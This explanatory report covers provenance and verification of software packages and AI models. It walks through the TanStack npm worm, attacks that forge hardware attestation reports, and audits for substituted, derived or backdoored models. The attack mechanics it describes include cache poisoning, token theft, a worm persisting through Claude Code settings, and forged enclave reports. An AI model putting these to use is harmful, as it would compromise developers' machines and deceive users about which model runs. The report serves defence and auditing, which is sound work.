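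The insurer can deal with this by recording how each claim was established. It can confirm a test score by running the test again. It can't repeat the laboratory's training, but it can give more weight to a record from a platform that observed the run than to a description the laboratory wrote afterwards. For a claim supported only by the laboratory's word, such as the removal of personal data, the insurer could also require an outside auditor's signature, though that would help only if the auditor had seen the data.

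## Why can a malicious release carry valid provenance?

A provenance record can be accurate even when the release it describes is malicious. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. All 84 had valid attestations naming TanStack's own repository and release process, because the attackers' code was running inside that process.

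### How the attackers got in

TanStack builds its packages on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows. When the release workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts in place of a stored password. TanStack's account of the attack, which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describes how the attackers obtained that token:

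1. They copied the repository, added malicious code to the copy and opened a pull request. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built outsiders' proposals to measure how they affected the size of the packages. It ran with the main project's privileges and without waiting for a maintainer's approval, so it executed the attackers' code.
2. That code altered a cache of downloaded packages, which TanStack's workflows shared to save time. The workflow's author had tried to limit it to read-only access, but that setting didn't cover the cache. Two minutes after the workflow saved the altered cache, the attackers emptied the pull request and closed it.
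3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the altered cache and ran the attackers' code, which read the identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

The hash in the cache's name was computed from the project's list of packages, so it still matched after the attackers changed the cached files.

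The release workflow's tests failed and it skipped its normal publishing step, but the malware still published one version of each of 42 packages at 19:20 UTC. A second merge had already started another release run, which the malware used to publish a second version of each package at 19:26.

### The spread to AI companies

The malware was a worm that stole credentials from computers that installed an infected package, looked for other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of those too. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages.

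The two Python packages were Mistral AI's library for calling its models and Guardrails AI, a framework for validating the inputs and outputs of language models. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to a developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. The nine malicious versions of its JavaScript packages didn't work because they pointed to a missing file. The malicious Python version, 2.4.6, worked on Linux, where it began collecting credentials as soon as a program imported it. It was on PyPI for roughly three hours.

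The attack also reached the computers of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which a thief could use to try to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's. The company found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificates.

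OpenAI had been introducing a minimum age for new packages, along with software to check their provenance, but the two computers did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI writes that those settings would have prevented the download. The minimum age would probably have been what blocked it, since TanStack's malicious versions would have passed a provenance check.

### What the critics said

VentureBeat reported that a scanner from the security company Socket flagged all 84 TanStack versions within six minutes, and added, "Provenance flagged zero." This is a fair criticism of buyers who treat a valid attestation as proof of safety, as VentureBeat says many do, but less so of provenance, which was never designed to recognise malware.

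Letting only one specific workflow, on one specific branch, publish packages would not have stopped this attack, because the stolen token came from TanStack's release workflow on its main branch. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, recommended this restriction to VentureBeat and called it a one-line fix, but VentureBeat acknowledges in its own list of remedies that it would not have stopped the attack. It would be better to give the token only to a separate publishing job that starts on a clean machine and doesn't use the shared cache.

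VentureBeat also described the attestations as SLSA level 3, as did *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), an early analysis from the security company StepSecurity. SLSA replied that the attestations were accurate but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require isolation between builds. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces lists a builder but no SLSA level, so users have to find out for themselves how well that builder isolates its jobs.

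### Would level 3 have stopped it?

Level 3 would have stopped the attackers' code from reaching the release workflow through the cache, because it requires that one build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses. Level 3 also keeps signing secrets out of a build's reach, so malicious code that got into the release workflow some other way would have had much more trouble producing a valid attestation of its own.

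SLSA doesn't assess what triggers a workflow or which permissions it has, so the workflow that ran a stranger's code is outside its scope. Even on a level 3 platform, the same mistake could let an attacker steal any other passwords available to that workflow.

SLSA's reply is correct, but partly by definition, because any platform that allows cache poisoning fails level 3. This definition only helps users who know the platform's real level before an attack, and here two publications that cover security got the level wrong even afterwards. To reach level 3 on GitHub, developers also have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so their users then depend on whoever controls the shared one.

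The attestations were accurate about the builder, repository, workflow and branch, but they could still mislead. Most readers would conclude that TanStack's workflow had built the packages from TanStack's source code, yet the packages contained a large file that the source did not. According to Kurmi, the malware could also write its own provenance statements and use the stolen token to get them signed.

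All 84 malicious TanStack versions would therefore have passed a check of the expected builder. GitHub's machines built them from the right repository, with the release workflow, on the main branch, so the insurer would have accepted them even if it had required all four conditions.

GitHub has since changed two defaults. GitHub (2026) announced on 18 June that its standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches an outsider's pull request into the kind of privileged workflow that TanStack used. Workflows that outsiders can trigger also can no longer write to the main branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has turned off its GitHub Actions caches.

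These changes block the route the attackers took, but some similar routes remain. A workflow can still fetch a stranger's code with other commands, and projects can opt out of the new protection. Neither change stops malicious code already in a release workflow from reading the token. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions of a package, all with valid provenance.

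### Reviews, alerts and rebuilding

SLSA proposes several controls to add to build provenance. They would have performed very differently against this attack.

Source review records show how a change entered a project's code, who was involved, and whether it met the project's review rules. A user can then refuse any package built from unreviewed code. This check would probably not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the release workflow was building a legitimate change. The malicious code came from the cache and was never on the main branch. Source records are more useful against someone who tries to get malicious code into the project's source.

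An alert for packages published from a failed run would have detected the attack, but too late to block the first malicious versions. Both release runs ended in failure, and packages appeared on npm while they were running. The first run ended eight seconds after its packages reached npm. The second set came almost five and a half minutes later, so an automatic block on further publishing might have stopped it. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first upload.

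The attackers triggered this alert by mistake, when their malware broke the tests. The postmortem describes this as luck, since a more careful attacker could have stayed unnoticed for hours longer. It suggests checking whether a release was published from an unexpected workflow step, which would work even if the tests passed.

Independent rebuilding would have been the most reliable of these checks, because an outside rebuilder's machines don't share the original project's cache. Kurmi compared a clean and an infected version of one TanStack package and found that the download had grown from 190 to 905 kilobytes and the number of files from 101 to 124. A rebuilder could have noticed that difference without requiring a bit-for-bit match. Users who got their packages from the rebuilder would not have received the malware, but they would have had to trust the rebuilder and wait for its copy.

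### Applying the controls to trained models

Isolation matters at least as much in training as in ordinary builds. Checkpoints in a long training run are similar to TanStack's cache, because a job that restarts after a crash loads a checkpoint that an earlier job saved. The platform should record each checkpoint's hash where the training code can't access it, and check the checkpoint against that hash before every restart.

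Review records work well for training scripts and settings, which people can read, but less well for data. Spending one minute on each of the insurer's 112,000 claims letters would take a reviewer about 1,870 hours, or roughly a working year. Instead, a second person could approve each new version of the dataset after reading a sample, and the record should state the sample size.

Alerts are probably the easiest control to transfer. The insurer's model registry could raise an alert whenever an incoming model doesn't match the recorded output of a training job. A failed job is a weaker warning sign in training than in software releases, because engineers sometimes have good reason to use a checkpoint from a crashed run.

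Rebuilding is the hardest check to apply to models, since hardly anyone can repeat a laboratory's training. The insurer could repeat its own fine-tuning on a second platform, but the weights would probably differ slightly, so the hashes would not match. It could instead give both models the same letters and have someone read the ones on which they disagree. This might reveal a crude alteration, but probably not a backdoor.

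### True records of bad models

In the TanStack case, the attackers corrupted the build. A true record can also accompany a bad model because of a malicious insider or poisoned input, and the insurer could face any of these:

- An intruder on the training platform alters the weights just before the platform hashes them. The record correctly names the job, the script and the data.
- An engineer changes the training script so that it labels every letter with a certain phrase as honest. The record correctly identifies that version of the script.
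- One of the vendor's labelers mislabels 90 letters. The record gives the right hash for the dataset, with those 90 letters in it.

| Control | Corrupted build | Malicious insider | Poisoned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 isolation | Blocks interference from other jobs | No help, because the job runs as declared | No help |
| Review records | No help if the bad code never enters the source | Helps if a second person has to approve the script | Helps only if the reviewer reads the right letters |
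| Alert on an unexpected release | Helps if the attacker skips a normal step | No help if the engineer uses the normal process | No help |
| Independent rebuilding, where possible | Can expose the difference | Reproduces the bad model | Reproduces the bad model |

Rebuilding the model doesn't expose the attacks in the last two columns, because repeating the training with the engineer's script or the vendor's letters reproduces the backdoor. The agreement between the two models may make people trust them more. To find the backdoor, the insurer has to examine the script and the letters themselves, or watch how the model behaves.

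### What the record is still worth

Even at level 2, provenance makes it hard to publish an impostor under a project's name, provided that users require it. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that Mistral's repository contained no commit or release run for the malicious Python version, 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the company's normal release process. If Mistral's genuine releases carried attestations from that process, a user who required one would have rejected 2.4.6. The bypass also makes VentureBeat's statement that every malicious version had valid level 3 provenance doubtful for versions other than TanStack's 84.

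After an attack, the provenance record helps investigators find the cause. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces names the workflow run that published the package. Anyone who opened that run's page could see that the tests had failed and that the workflow had skipped its publishing step.

The record can also speed up a recall. The first outside report listed 14 of TanStack's 42 affected packages, and the maintainers scanned all 295 of their packages to find the rest. A search for attestations naming either of the two runs should have produced the full list at once. The altered cache was in place from 11:29 until TanStack cleared its caches at about 21:30, so any release with a recorded time in those ten hours deserves suspicion, even if nobody has found malware in it.

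For trained models, the most valuable use of provenance may be finding which ones a compromise affected. Suppose the insurer learns that one of its training containers included the malicious version of Guardrails AI. Its bills of materials show which containers had that version, and its provenance records show which models it trained in them, on which dates and under which service accounts. The insurer can then replace those accounts' credentials and retrain the affected models. It should do this on a rebuilt platform, because an intruder who controlled the old one could have falsified its records from the time they gained control.

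Withdrawing a bad version doesn't clean the machines that ran it. The npm worm added instructions to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, two programming tools, so it would start again after the user deleted the package. Kurmi also warns victims to disconnect an infected computer before they cancel its stolen npm tokens, because the malware may respond by wiping the owner's files.

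## Can a user confirm which model is actually running?

A provenance record describes a file, but the user of a remote service can't see which file the server loaded. A provider could sign and publish a large model and then answer requests with a smaller, cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the original weights. Some of these may only have been running compressed copies, which customers would still want to know about.

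A user can request a hardware-signed record of what the server loaded, or compare the model's answers or weights with those of a known model.

### A report signed by the processor

Confidential computing runs software in an isolated environment, called an enclave, that the machine's own administrators are not supposed to be able to read or alter. In the cloud, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. Intel's technology for this is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how TDX shows an outsider what is inside. For the insurer, it could work like this:

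1. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never holds.
2. The processor's TDX module hashes the software that the virtual machine starts with. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The insurer's application sends a random number. The virtual machine requests a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The random number shows that the report is new.
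4. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel.
5. The graphics processor (GPU) signs its own report, which states its firmware version and whether it is in confidential mode.
6. The application checks both signatures and compares the measurement with the expected value. Only if they match does it encrypt a claims letter with the enclave's public key and send it.

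If somebody had changed the software in the virtual machine, the measurement would be different and the insurer's application would keep the letter.

### Adding the model's hash

The measurement in step 2 doesn't normally cover the model, because the server loads the weights from disk after it starts. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, computes a hash tree over the weights, like the one in Sigstore's log, and puts the top hash in the enclave's start-up configuration, which the measurement does cover. Whenever the server reads part of the weights from disk, the operating system checks that part against the tree.

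If an administrator swaps the weights, the read will therefore fail. If the administrator also changes the top hash in the configuration, the measurement will change and the client will refuse to connect.

The client also needs to know which measurement to expect. Tinfoil builds each release on GitHub and records the expected measurements in a public log, which the client checks before it sends any data. This makes a secret substitution hard, but an attacker who took over the release process, as happened at TanStack, could publish a malicious version with a matching measurement.

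Chantasantitam and colleagues extend the idea to training. Their system hashes a job's inputs and outputs inside the enclave and puts the hashes in the signed report. It can cover fine-tuning, model compression, or a single chat. Training jobs often read records from disk in random order, so the system uses a hash that doesn't depend on their order. The overhead was under 11% for common operations. With such a report, the insurer would no longer have to trust its training platform's administrators to record honestly which letters went into the model.

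### Systems in use and what they cost

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on Apple's own chips until 2026, when Apple began extending it to Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices will trust only software Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish every binary for outside researchers to inspect. Apple presents these measures as protection for users' data. The announcement doesn't mention a published hash of the model's weights, so it is unclear whether an outsider could confirm which model gave an answer.

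Companies can also rent this kind of hardware. Google offers confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100 GPU, and Microsoft's Azure supports confidential GPUs. On NVIDIA's newer B300 systems, several tenants can share the network that connects the GPUs. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a tenant can't yet get signed evidence of what software manages this network or how it routes traffic.

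The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on the configuration. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. Throughput fell by 1–3% on well-configured servers, 30–40% with standard software, and 10–13% when training on eight GPUs.

The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each instruction from the main processor takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, sending them one at a time made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%. The two researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they also report the unfavorable results and explain what caused them. They did not test whether the protection works.

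### A device for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone forge these reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit board, called an interposer, that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system.

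The recorded traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When the processor signs something, it looks up values in a small table, and the secret key determines which ones. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of each table entry can tell which entries the processor reads and so recover the key piece by piece. The researchers needed to watch only one signing operation.

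They extracted the key from a fully updated machine. Intel's system uses this key to authenticate the machine's reports, so they could sign a report with any content on any computer. They could also present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the GPU check while running a language-model application with no protection. A dishonest host could deceive the insurer in the same way by sending a report with the right measurement while running a different model.

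Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, which current servers use. It also let the researchers extract signing keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

### Replies and later attacks

Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company doesn't plan any mitigation. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Creative Collaboration's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which includes the criticism that none of the three makes the exclusion prominent. The criticism is fair, because many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the data center's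 owner.

A better memory encryption engine would fix the problem, but the engine is part of the processor, and Intel has told the researchers that an update can't change it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for new hardware is unrealistic for now and proposes that organisations endorse the particular machines they guard. Intel likewise suggests that platform owners use certificates to identify the machines they control.

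Such a list would help a lot against outsiders. If an attacker buys a server, extracts its key at home and uses it to impersonate a machine in a well-guarded data centre, the client rejects the report because that processor isn't on the list. Apple keeps a similar record, an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in its fleet. For the components that could leak users' data, it also requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough. But a list doesn't protect the insurer from a technician at the listed data centre.

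Some of the attacks published in 2026 don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. Those processors derive their report-signing keys from that secret, so the attacker can forge reports that describe an insecure machine as up to date. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw in some newer processors that could let a host's administrator interfere with a confidential virtual machine. AMD is issuing updates for this flaw. Researchers also found that a malicious host could infer data from a TDX machine by watching its memory use. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this.

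A signed report is still good evidence of which model is running when an intruder has taken over only the provider's software, as long as the processor is patched and on the client's list. It is much weaker evidence when the attacker is the provider itself.

### Comparing answers with a known copy

If the insurer has a copy of the model, it can send the same prompts to the service and to its own copy. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even identical copies will often give different answers. The test therefore has to compare patterns across many answers.

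*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that requires only one answer from the service per prompt. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the service's answer, and finds where that answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. If its answers repeatedly rank near the top or bottom, something differs from the trusted copy. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and switch to the real model during it.

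A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. If it did this for 5% of them, an audit with 200 prompts would receive about ten substituted answers, and most of these might look normal. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also choose their own settings for randomness and repetition and often add hidden instructions, usually without documenting any of this. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference setup may mistake these choices for fraud. The paper therefore compares the answers with what the model could produce under a range of honest settings.

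Auditors who don't have a model's weights need a trusted service that runs the same model for comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses one to audit relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models. With more trusted services for comparison, auditors can also try to identify which model a relay has substituted.

The insurer's own fraud model is easier to test because it returns a score instead of text. The insurer can mix some old letters into its daily requests and compare the scores with those from its own copy of the model, allowing for tiny differences caused by different processors. This test would quickly expose a different model but could miss a backdoored copy.

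### Testing whether one model derives from another

A user may instead suspect that a model presented as original is a modified version of someone else's. This matters for licensing, and for safety if the source model is poisoned. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests for this using only the models' answers.

The researchers give the suspect model and its candidate parent the same short, random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and record the first token of each answer. The similarity, μ, is the share of prompts where the two tokens match. Unrelated models often agree too, so no fixed value of μ proves a relationship. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that can't be its parents. They conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate only if μ is significantly higher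 than the suspect's similarity to every control.

Suppose the suspect matches the candidate parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 430. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 36,000 tests. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages (52 matches against 43), the gap would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the result would be inconclusive. The threshold is also stricter when there are more controls. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

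The evaluation covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test was right 90–95% of the time when it named a parent, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. It was about as accurate with 500 prompts when they were chosen from those on which the known models tend to disagree.

With more prompts, the test found more of the true parents but also produced more false matches, because it began to detect slight similarities between models that had merely trained on similar text. The statistical threshold limits errors due to chance, but it can't correct for this. The choice of controls matters even more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls, the share of matches that were correct fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other, more varied set.

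For merged models, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to return a set of likely parent models, with a chosen level of confidence that the set includes all of them.

If the weights are public, comparing them directly is usually more accurate. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares weights sampled from the same positions in each model, reading 100–300 megabytes of a model that may be 15 gigabytes. It identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in its test and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the actual false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

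The tool also detects quantized copies. A four-bit copy of one Mistral model scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. This could be useful on Hugging Face, where more than 60% of models have no documented parent.

### What later training does to the result

Both kinds of test usually still work after light fine-tuning, because it barely changes most weights, but heavy fine-tuning is harder to handle. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) trained descendants of one model and unrelated models on the same new text. The results of existing tests largely depended on how similar the new text was to the old, and the tests could miss the real relationship. The paper's own method looks for traces of the random numbers a model starts with before training. It identified the right descendants after further training on children's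 stories and on computer code.

Distillation trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The two need not share any weights, so tests that compare weights can't detect it. Researchers disagree about whether these tests should. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), for example, counts distilled models as unrelated when it scores its methods. That is reasonable for checking whether someone copied a file, but it doesn't help a user who worries that the new model learned the old one's faults.

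Tests on a model's answers are more likely to work here. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares outputs from 250 runs of each model and works even if the models share no weights. It recommends using the method to suggest relationships to investigate further. Such evidence can support little more than that, since two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same websites.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make all of this harder. Nikolić and colleagues assume the maker isn't trying to evade their test, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that other researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust.

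### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. It had compared how widely the attention weights vary in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the group also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

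Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

The correlation is suspicious because, in HonestAGI's comparisons, unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived ones above 0.9. But HonestAGI chose both the measure and the comparison models, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to rerun the comparisons. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that it reused the weights. Huawei could have strengthened its case with checkpoints from early in training, which would have been hard to fake convincingly. The published evidence does not settle whether Huawei reused the weights.

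In a similar case in March 2026, a model name was enough to identify the base of Composer 2, which Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had released without saying what it was built on. VentureBeat reports that a developer found the name, which began with "kimi-k2p5", by intercepting a request from the software. Cursor soon confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). After that much further training, a statistical test might well have been inconclusive.

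### Whom the user still has to trust

| Method | What a positive result shows | What the user needs | Whom the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware report that covers the weights | The server loaded exactly these weights | The expected measurement and a list of accepted machines | The chipmakers, the people with access to the machine, and whoever published the measurement |
| Comparison of answers | The service behaved like the known model on the tested prompts | A copy of the model, or a trusted service that runs it | The provider, to treat tests like other requests |
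| Derivation test on answers | The model resembles a candidate parent more than it resembles the controls | The candidate parent and suitable controls | Whoever chose the controls |
| Derivation test on weights | The weights probably come from a known model | The weights of both models | The provider, to run the same weights it published |

The insurer could run its fraud model in a confidential virtual machine, include the weights' hash in the attestation report and accept only processors that the cloud provider has listed as its own. The old letters it mixes into its requests would be a separate check that doesn't depend on the chipmaker's keys.

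The insurer has fewer options when a model's weights are secret and its provider offers no hardware report. It can save the service's answers to a fixed set of questions and repeat the questions every month. A clear shift in the answers would suggest that the provider had changed the model or its settings, but the insurer still couldn't tell whether it had been getting the advertised model before the change.

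## Who signs and documents models today, and who must?

A user can check where a model came from only if its publisher provides evidence, such as a signature or a record of its training. In the last large count, which covers 2023, hardly any publishers on Hugging Face did this. A few publishers now sign everything they release, but most of the laws that will require better records don't apply until December 2027.

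### How a customer checks an NVIDIA model

NVIDIA publishes models in an online catalogue called NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models there since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer this. A "Signed" badge on a model's page helps customers find signed models, but it doesn't replace verifying the signature, because the badge comes from the same website as the model.

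To verify a model, the customer has to:

1. install the open-source model-signing program, preferably after checking the program's own hash, since a fake copy could approve anything;
2. download the model and its separate signature file;
3. download NVIDIA's public certificate;
4. run the program, which compares the files with the signed list and reports any mismatch.

Many customers run NVIDIA's ready-made containers, called NIMs, which download the model automatically. The container checks the files' checksums, but the customer has to check the model's signature separately. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer first looks up which configuration the container is using, finds the matching model version in a list inside the container, and downloads that version and its signature by hand.

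The documented procedure checks a fresh copy of the model in a new folder, so it would still succeed if an attacker had altered only the copy that the container loads. To rule this out, a customer has to run the check on the container's own files. NVIDIA's certificate and the model also both come from NVIDIA's servers. Somebody who controlled those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, although a customer who had kept an older copy of the certificate would notice.

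Even a perfect signature check shows only that NVIDIA published the files. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened between Meta's training run and the signing.

### Kaggle's automatic signatures

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's data science site, intended to spare publishers all the work of signing models. The publisher uploads a model as usual. Kaggle signs it through Sigstore, using the publisher's login, and stores the signature beside the model. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. Users can repeat the check in a notebook on the site or on their own computer.

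A hub that adopted this could sign nearly all its new models, since publishers don't have to do anything. But the signature would prove only that someone uploaded the file while logged in to a particular account. A thief with a stolen login would get a valid signature, and so would an impostor with a look-alike account, although the impostor's signature would carry the look-alike name. Users would still have to read the account name carefully to tell whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account, though OpenSSF writes that they no longer have to guess.

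The hub also handles the file before signing it, so an intruder at the hub could alter the model first. A publisher avoids this risk by signing the model on its own machines at the end of training. OpenSSF calls the Kaggle work an experiment, and it doesn't show that every model on Kaggle has a signature.

### What Hugging Face and the clouds have enforced

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits and marks the ones it can verify. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing as of April 2024. It also didn't share the signers' public keys and refused the researchers access to them. Users therefore couldn't repeat the check and had to trust the hub's label. A publisher can avoid this by adding a signature in the OpenSSF format to the repository, but then users have to run the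 verification program themselves.

The most concrete evidence on whether large clouds require signatures comes from Unit 42's attacks, which used abandoned names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and a file swapped during an upload to Vertex AI. None would have worked if the platform had required a signature from the original publisher or the customer. Google has since blocked both kinds of attack by other means. The tests show only how the two platforms behaved by default when tested, and either company may have added signature checks since. Customers who supply their own container can also build a signature check into it.

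A signature protects only the people who check it. Nobody knows how many do, because checks happen on users' machines and usually leave no public trace. Anyone can count published signatures, and all the adoption figures below measure publishing rather than checking.

### How many publishers sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three registries of ordinary software: Maven Central for Java, PyPI for Python and Docker Hub for containers. They included only projects with at least five versions so they could follow changes over time. The figures are for 2023, and the last column is the product of the other two.

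| Registry | What people sign | Share signed | Valid signatures among those | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% | About 71% |
| Docker Hub | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% | About 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.06% | 23.9% | About 0.015% |

Publishers on Hugging Face had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits. Of those signatures, 296 were valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits.

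The researchers counted a signature as invalid whenever the hub didn't mark it as verified, so the three-quarters that failed weren't necessarily forgeries. Without the keys, the researchers couldn't tell why a signature had failed; the publisher may have forgotten to give the hub a key. On Maven Central and PyPI, where they could see the reasons, over 99% of failures came from problems with keys, such as missing or expired ones. Some of the expired keys were still valid when the maintainer used them, so the failure rate for Maven Central is slightly too high.

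These numbers are out of date because they end 18 months before OpenSSF published its format for signing models. Counting signed commits would also miss a signature that a publisher stores as a separate file. The numbers count changes instead of models, and a signed commit shows only who made one change. The next change to the same model may be unsigned.

In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) searched 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research copy of the world's public code repositories, and found signatures on 17.59% of them. This figure covers commits to code, so it can't be used as an estimate for models.

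It is also a poor measure of how many programmers sign, because GitHub signs commits with its own key when somebody edits a file or merges a change on its website. Mockus found that 49.0% of the 62.6 million authors had no signed commits, and 50.3% had signed commits but only ones signed by a platform. Only 0.74% had used a key that appeared to be personal. That last figure is probably slightly low because Mockus has not yet matched one newer type of key, used for about 1% of signed commits, to its owners.

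A platform's signature still has some value because it shows that the change went through a logged-in account. But if hubs adopt automatic signing as Kaggle tested it, the number of signed models could rise very quickly in the same way, and interpreting that number would require knowing whose keys made the signatures.

### Why people sign

The four registries differ in their rules and tools, and Schorlemmer and colleagues used those differences to test what makes people sign.

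The registry's policy had by far the largest effect on signing. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and almost every file there has one. The exceptions are mostly packages it took in from other registries. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell.

Better tools improved the quality of signatures but didn't increase their number. Docker's built-in signing tool checks each signature when creating it, so none of the signatures on Docker Hub were faulty, but publishers signed only 1% of the image versions there.

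News of attacks made no measurable difference to signing rates. The April 2019 data theft from Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there didn't rise until the start of 2020, after an unrelated update made information about images more visible. The researchers also found no effect from the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest supply-chain attacks on record, or from the government initiatives that followed it.

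A project that had signed once was about 40 times as likely to sign again as the average project, except on Maven Central, where nearly everybody signs. The paper concludes that getting started is the hard part. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if a small group of security-minded maintainers always signed and everyone else never did.

The comparison assumes that maintainers behave similarly on all four registries. Java packages often come from companies, which may be more willing to sign than a student who uploads a model to Hugging Face, but this would hardly explain a gap between 97% and 1%. Hugging Face would probably get more models signed by requiring signatures, or by making them automatic, than by publishing another warning.

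### Two sets of government guidance

Governments have so far mostly given advice. The guide from New Zealand's NCSC and agencies in seven other countries recommends that organisations require bills of materials from their suppliers, keep a list of approved model versions, and hold outside data on an isolated system until somebody has tested it. For each risk, it gives a question to ask vendors, such as how they verify that a saved model is not compromised. It sets no minimum and leaves each organisation to choose its own priorities.

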